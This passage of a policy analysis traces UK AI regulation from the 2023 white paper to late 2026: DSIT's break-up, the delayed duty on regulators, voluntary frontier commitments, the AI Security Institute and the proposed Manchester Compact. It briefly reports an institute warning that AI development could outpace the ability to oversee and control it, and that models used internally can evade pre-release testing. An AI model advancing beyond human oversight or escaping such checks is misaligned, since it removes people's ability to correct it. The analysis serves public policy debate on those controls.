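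DSIT meant to decide in the updated roadmap whether a more independent body should take over the central functions. That roadmap was not among the 24 actions, and the question of who should run the functions arose instead when the department ceased to exist.

On 22 July 2026 the government announced that it would move DSIT's work to other departments. Markson's *Committee chair seeks answers on DSIT breakup* (2026) described this as one of Andy Burnham's first moves as prime minister. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigns AI strategy, AI adoption in the public sector and the AI Security Institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. A new AI taskforce would lead overall strategy from the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Telecoms and online safety went to the culture department, and science and innovation to the business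 department.

Neither AI regulation nor the central functions are on that list. AI regulation had previously been a distinct responsibility. The UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* includes "AI regulation" among a junior minister's duties. MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026) reported on 10 September that a small number of policy areas still had no settled department, and that the government expected to place them by the end of the month. The Cabinet Office was responsible for overall AI strategy, while the business department kept some AI policy, including growth, innovation and infrastructure.

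The Cabinet Office is the most likely home for the central functions because it is responsible for strategy. The Institute for Government says responsibility for AI lies there and in the new prime minister's office. The move could help, because regulators answer to many departments and the Cabinet Office is better placed than most to bring those departments together. It could also sideline the functions, because the transfer's stated purpose was to speed up the use of AI in public services and the economy, and a team that tracks AI risks and checks on regulators does not obviously contribute to that.

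The Institute for Government thought the creation of DSIT had been a rare case of a reorganisation with a clear logic, because it brought related policies together. DSIT's break-up separated some of them again, at least for AI regulation.

### The duty that waited for evidence

The missing monitoring report matters most for the duty to have due regard, the one legal change the white paper anticipated. Most respondents to the consultation agreed, somewhat or strongly, that the duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates while leaving them flexible. Nearly a quarter warned that regulators would need more resources and skills to carry it out. About a third wanted further legislation to make the framework work, and many of them suggested wider powers for regulators, particularly to investigate AI. Others feared that rushing the duty would disrupt regulation and innovation, and recommended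 a trial period without it.

Ministers sided with the cautious group. In February 2024 DSIT still anticipated introducing the duty after an initial period without it, but said it would not rush and would first "evaluate whether it is necessary and effective". The decision would depend partly on the regulators' strategies, the review of their powers, and the government's wider plans for AI legislation. Waiting was reasonable, since regulators had only just received their guidance, and a duty to consider principles they lacked the staff to apply might have produced little more than paperwork.

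But waiting to create a duty to consider the principles makes sense only if someone is collecting the evidence. The January 2026 template for regulators' plans mentions neither the duty nor any intention to create it, and the AI minister's letter to MPs that September did not commit to it either. Regulators still have the voluntary arrangement that officials had meant to be temporary.

DSIT was to decide whether to end that arrangement based on whether monitoring showed that it worked. The first monitoring report was supposed to assess how well the principles were working, whether regulators had issued the guidance businesses needed, including joint guidance, and whether the government should legislate. The earlier proposals were to include the data sources and measures of success.

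Without published monitoring, nobody outside government can apply this test. Regulators' strategies and annual reports are a poor substitute because each covers one sector and the regulator is judging itself. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had to gather its evidence from scratch, and most of it was evidence of harm and of gaps in the law.

Choosing a remedy requires evidence of why regulation failed as well as evidence of harm. If applicants suffer discrimination because a regulator has neglected the fairness principle, a duty to consider that principle might help. If the regulator took the principle seriously but had no power to act, the duty would change nothing, and Parliament would have to extend the regulator's powers. If it had the powers but no one who understood the software, it would need money. Telling these cases apart requires comparing what regulators did with what they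 were able to do, across the whole economy.

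## Rules for frontier AI developers, from the white paper to late 2026

In the white paper, DSIT judged foundation models by their uses, as it did all other AI. The department acknowledged that large language models, the foundation models behind chatbots, had developed beyond expectations in the previous four years. But it thought regulating them specifically would be "premature", because such rules could stifle innovation and slow AI adoption.

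DSIT suggested one possible duty for developers, to report any model trained with more than a set amount of compute (the processing power used in training). Compute is easier to measure than data or talent, so the government could use these reports to see who was building the largest models without restricting anyone. The central risk team was supposed to watch for existential risks, but if it had found one in a new model, no regulator could have stopped the developer from releasing it.

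### Bletchley and the voluntary commitments

Ministers soon developed a separate policy for frontier AI. Before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan, asked seven leading AI companies to publish their safety policies, and according to DSIT all seven did. At the summit, 28 countries and the EU agreed the Bletchley Declaration, expressing shared concern about the most powerful systems and willingness to work together on them. Some of the countries and companies also agreed that governments would help test the next generation of models before and after release.

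The government published a guide to nine safety practices for developers, including testing models for dangerous capabilities, protecting model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft, and giving outsiders a way to report faults. Another is "responsible capability scaling", in which a company plans in advance what safeguards it will use as its models become more capable.

The new AI Safety Institute was set up to test advanced models, research AI safety, and share what it learned with governments, companies and the public. DSIT said the institute would not declare any system safe, because it was unclear whether existing techniques could justify such a verdict. The institute was not a regulator. If it found a dangerous capability, it would discuss safeguards with the developer and work with the rest of government. The arrangement therefore relied on developers to provide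 their models and to act on the results.

DSIT recognised the weaknesses of voluntary commitments. Companies were competing intensely to release more capable systems, and their commercial interests might not match the public's. If many more firms learned to build such systems, holding them all to voluntary promises would be much harder.

### Why DSIT came to favour binding duties

In its February 2024 response to the consultation, DSIT kept the use-based approach for most AI but argued that it might fail for "highly capable general-purpose AI", its term for foundation models that can do a wide variety of tasks and match or exceed the most advanced models of the day.

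One model can be part of a hospital's diagnostic software, an insurer's pricing tool and many other products, so it does not fit within any one regulator's remit. The Information Commissioner's Office can already take action against developers under data protection law, as can the Competition and Markets Authority under competition and consumer law. DSIT accepted that some regulators had such powers, but thought that many would struggle to enforce existing rules against the companies that train the most powerful models, and that some risks might fall outside every regulator's remit.

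A fault in a general-purpose model can also cause problems across the economy. DSIT gave the example of a biased model that could cause discrimination in both healthcare and recruitment. A health regulator and an equality regulator might each deal with the discrimination in their own field while the model remained biased.

The organisations that use the model cannot be expected to remove the fault either, even where the law holds them liable for it, as in the Count Your Pennies case. DSIT therefore thought that duties on developers might deal with such risks more effectively, and it expected that every country would eventually want some binding measures.

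This reasoning is sound for faults that originate in the model but weaker for harms that depend on how people use it, since a developer cannot supervise every employer. DSIT still relied on existing regulators for those harms. The new duties would apply to only a few companies, which might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks, meet corporate governance standards, and take steps against misuse and unfair bias. DSIT also saw growing agreement that governments should explore testing the most powerful models before release. Such testing matters most for openly released models, because developers cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

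### Thresholds and conditions for a law

A law that covers only the most powerful models needs a way to identify them. DSIT proposed thresholds based on forecasts of a model's capabilities, using the compute used to train it and its results on capability tests in risky areas.

Compute thresholds and capability tests each make up for a weakness of the other. Before training starts, a company knows roughly how much compute it will use, so a compute threshold can give the government early notice. But as training methods improve, a later model may match an earlier one's capabilities with less compute and fall below the threshold. Capability tests would catch that model, but only after it exists and if someone has thought to test for the danger. DSIT wanted "dynamic" thresholds that could change with the technology, which developers would have found harder to plan around than a fixed number.

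DSIT also set five conditions for legislating:

- Existing safeguards were no longer adequate.
- The government had identified measures that would reduce the risks in a targeted way.
- It was not confident that all relevant parties would carry out voluntary measures effectively.
- Existing legal powers could not deal with the risks.
- Binding measures would significantly reduce risk without unduly holding back innovation and competition.

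DSIT justified this caution by arguing that a law passed too soon might miss the real risks, go out of date quickly, or deter companies from innovating. The EU's experience partly supports this argument, because lawmakers there had to add rules for general-purpose models to a draft written before ChatGPT. But it also shows that legislators can update a draft before passing it.

The objection to waiting is that the public bears the risk in the meantime. DSIT itself wrote that frontier developers were building systems that "outpace the ability of government and regulators to make them safe". A new law also takes time to draft, pass and implement, so ministers who wait for clear evidence of harm will act well after the harm has begun.

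The choice between these positions depends largely on whether warning signs appear before serious harm. If tests reveal a dangerous capability early enough, ministers can safely wait and write a better law. DSIT hoped the institute would provide such warnings, but they are of limited use if nobody has the power to act on them. The five conditions also favour delay, because doubt about any one of them is enough to postpone a law and no level of risk obliges ministers to propose one.

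### Labour's promise of a law

Labour won the July 2024 election with a manifesto that promised binding regulation of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. DSIT had outlined a similar approach that February, but with conditions. Two weeks after the election, the government announced its planned laws in the King's Speech. It did not list an AI bill, and said only that it would seek to establish appropriate legislation for these developers.

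Ministers then postponed the bill, and growth became the priority. In January 2025 the government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan, written by the technology investor Matt Clifford. Most of its 50 recommendations were about computing power, data, skills and getting more organisations to use AI. One was that regulators should report each year on how they had enabled innovation and growth, and Kendall and Kyle asked them to do so a year later. Ball (2026) recalled in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had repeatedly said growth would depend in part on AI.

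In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The institute was to concentrate on serious risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime, not on bias. A year earlier, its tasks had included assessing the effects of AI systems on society. After the change, the government's experts on frontier models were unlikely to look for the bias that had led a model to reject a job applicant. The institute gained no legal power over developers.

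### New powers through a cyber security bill

Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026, and calls for regulation grew that autumn. Wingate (2026), in *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*, reported that by 22 September the UK had not signed a Finnish-led declaration calling for human control of AI and mandatory measures before release. In October, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described a government struggling to agree on how far rules should go and which risks they should address.

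On 12 October the AI minister told Parliament in a statement, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks (Narayan, 2026). He announced plans for responding to serious incidents involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. He also said ministers were considering changing the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, to cover AI cyber risks and loss of control. The changes might, for example, require organisations to identify and report near misses.

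The bill mainly aims to protect essential services such as health, energy and water. It would also extend the rules to data centres and managed IT providers, and require organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government find out how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation (detailed rules that ministers make under an Act) and consultation with industry would follow.

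Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. She thought it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with very broad discretion to inspect them and test their products. The two descriptions are compatible, because a clause with a modest stated purpose can still give ministers wide powers. How far those powers reach in practice would depend on the secondary legislation. If Smith is right, the clause could give the UK compulsory access to frontier models without an AI bill, at least for cyber risks. It would less clearly allow the government to act on a model that discriminated against job applicants.

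The bill had not become law by 30 November, when the Prime Minister's Office said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that the government "will pass" it. That day, Burnham accepted that the bill did not fully address the wider problems of AI.

### The Manchester Compact

Burnham made his most important statement on frontier AI on 30 November, to the Liaison Committee, whose members chair the other Commons committees. Three days earlier, attackers had hit the Department for Work and Pensions' computer systems. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack indicated the use of AI tools. According to the transcript in the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined.

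He also read from a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute (2026), which warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, with evidence that this was speeding up development. The institute believed, while highly uncertain, that AI could advance "faster than the ability to oversee and control" it. Testing before release could miss this danger, because a company may use a powerful model in its own research for months before selling it to anyone.

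Burnham proposed an international agreement, the Manchester Compact. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that he hoped the G20 group of large economies would agree to it at their summit in November 2027, during the UK's presidency. It would rest on four principles: human control of AI, openness from developers, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The institute was to publish proposals for international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

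The principles correspond to several of the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had listed twelve days earlier.

| Task | Voluntary arrangement since 2023 | Gap listed by MPs in November 2026 | Burnham's principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting access to a model | Companies pledged priority access to the institute | No statutory power to demand access | Independent experts can check how developers manage risks |
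| Checking safety claims | Companies published their own safety policies | Independent verification | The same experts might work inside the companies |
| Learning about incidents | A government guide recommends ways to report faults | Mandatory incident reporting | Developers report incidents quickly |
| Stopping a dangerous model | The institute raises its concerns with the developer | Power to stop | People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in |

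The principle in the last row is the least developed. It does not specify who could order a company to stop, or whether that body could act while a model was used only inside the company. The MPs listed controls on training and internal use as a separate gap.

Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that countries should agree common principles before the UK legislated further. There is a good case for this order, because the leading developers are mostly in the US and China and would find one set of rules easier to follow than many. But the UK cannot control the timetable. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, pointed out that the plan needs the support of the US and China. In September, US President Donald Trump had told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence", hours before Burnham proposed global standards there (Hits Radio,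 *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*).

If the UK legislates only after an agreement, either country can delay British law by refusing to sign. Burnham acknowledged that governments might have to introduce safeguards before the summit. Even a successful compact would probably commit governments rather than companies, so Parliament would still have to pass a law to make the compact's principles binding on developers in the UK.

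### The 2024 conditions in late 2026

Ministers have largely accepted that existing safeguards are no longer adequate. The institute's letter is the best evidence, because it comes from the body that DSIT set up to provide early warning. The letter is an openly uncertain forecast, but DSIT did not ask for certainty. Narayan's statement that the government could not rely solely on the companies is further evidence.

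Work on targeted measures is less advanced. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee named several that could apply to a small number of developers, including access to models, evidence of safety before release, and incident reporting. But the first gap it identified was that the government had not yet defined the harms or the acceptable level of risk. Until ministers do that, they cannot set the capability thresholds DSIT proposed or say which test results should prevent a release.

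Evidence on the voluntary commitments is mixed. The institute still tests the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so the arrangement has been valuable to the government. But Narayan also said that ministers had spent weeks working with the companies and the US government "to retain access", so that access is not secure. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, described the institute as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grew.

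Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs in October that they had left over safety concerns, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), said in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* that Anthropic had redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how the company used AI to keep AI safe. A company may have good reasons to redact such evidence, including security, but outsiders then have to trust its judgement. DSIT's condition was about whether "all relevant parties" would keep their commitments, and it is hard to be confident that they will.

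No UK regulator has the legal power to demand a frontier model for testing or prevent its release, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights found. The government's amendment to the cyber security bill suggests that ministers consider current powers insufficient for AI cyber risks.

The government now bases its case against a law on the effect on innovation and competition. On 6 December the Business Secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing of advanced models. He argued that most frontier AI comes from the US and China, so a British law would have limited effect and could restrict access to foreign technology (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). He told the BBC that such a law was "not something any one country could pass" (quoted in Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*,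 2026).

Reynolds's concern is reasonable, because the UK is a much smaller market than the US or the EU and a company could launch elsewhere first. How likely that is depends on what the law requires. The leading companies already let the institute test their models, so requiring them to continue would add little burden, as would requiring them to report serious incidents. A power to block releases could be a much greater burden, and would give them a stronger reason to keep new models out of the UK. His objection is therefore a better argument against that power than against compulsory testing, which he rejected.
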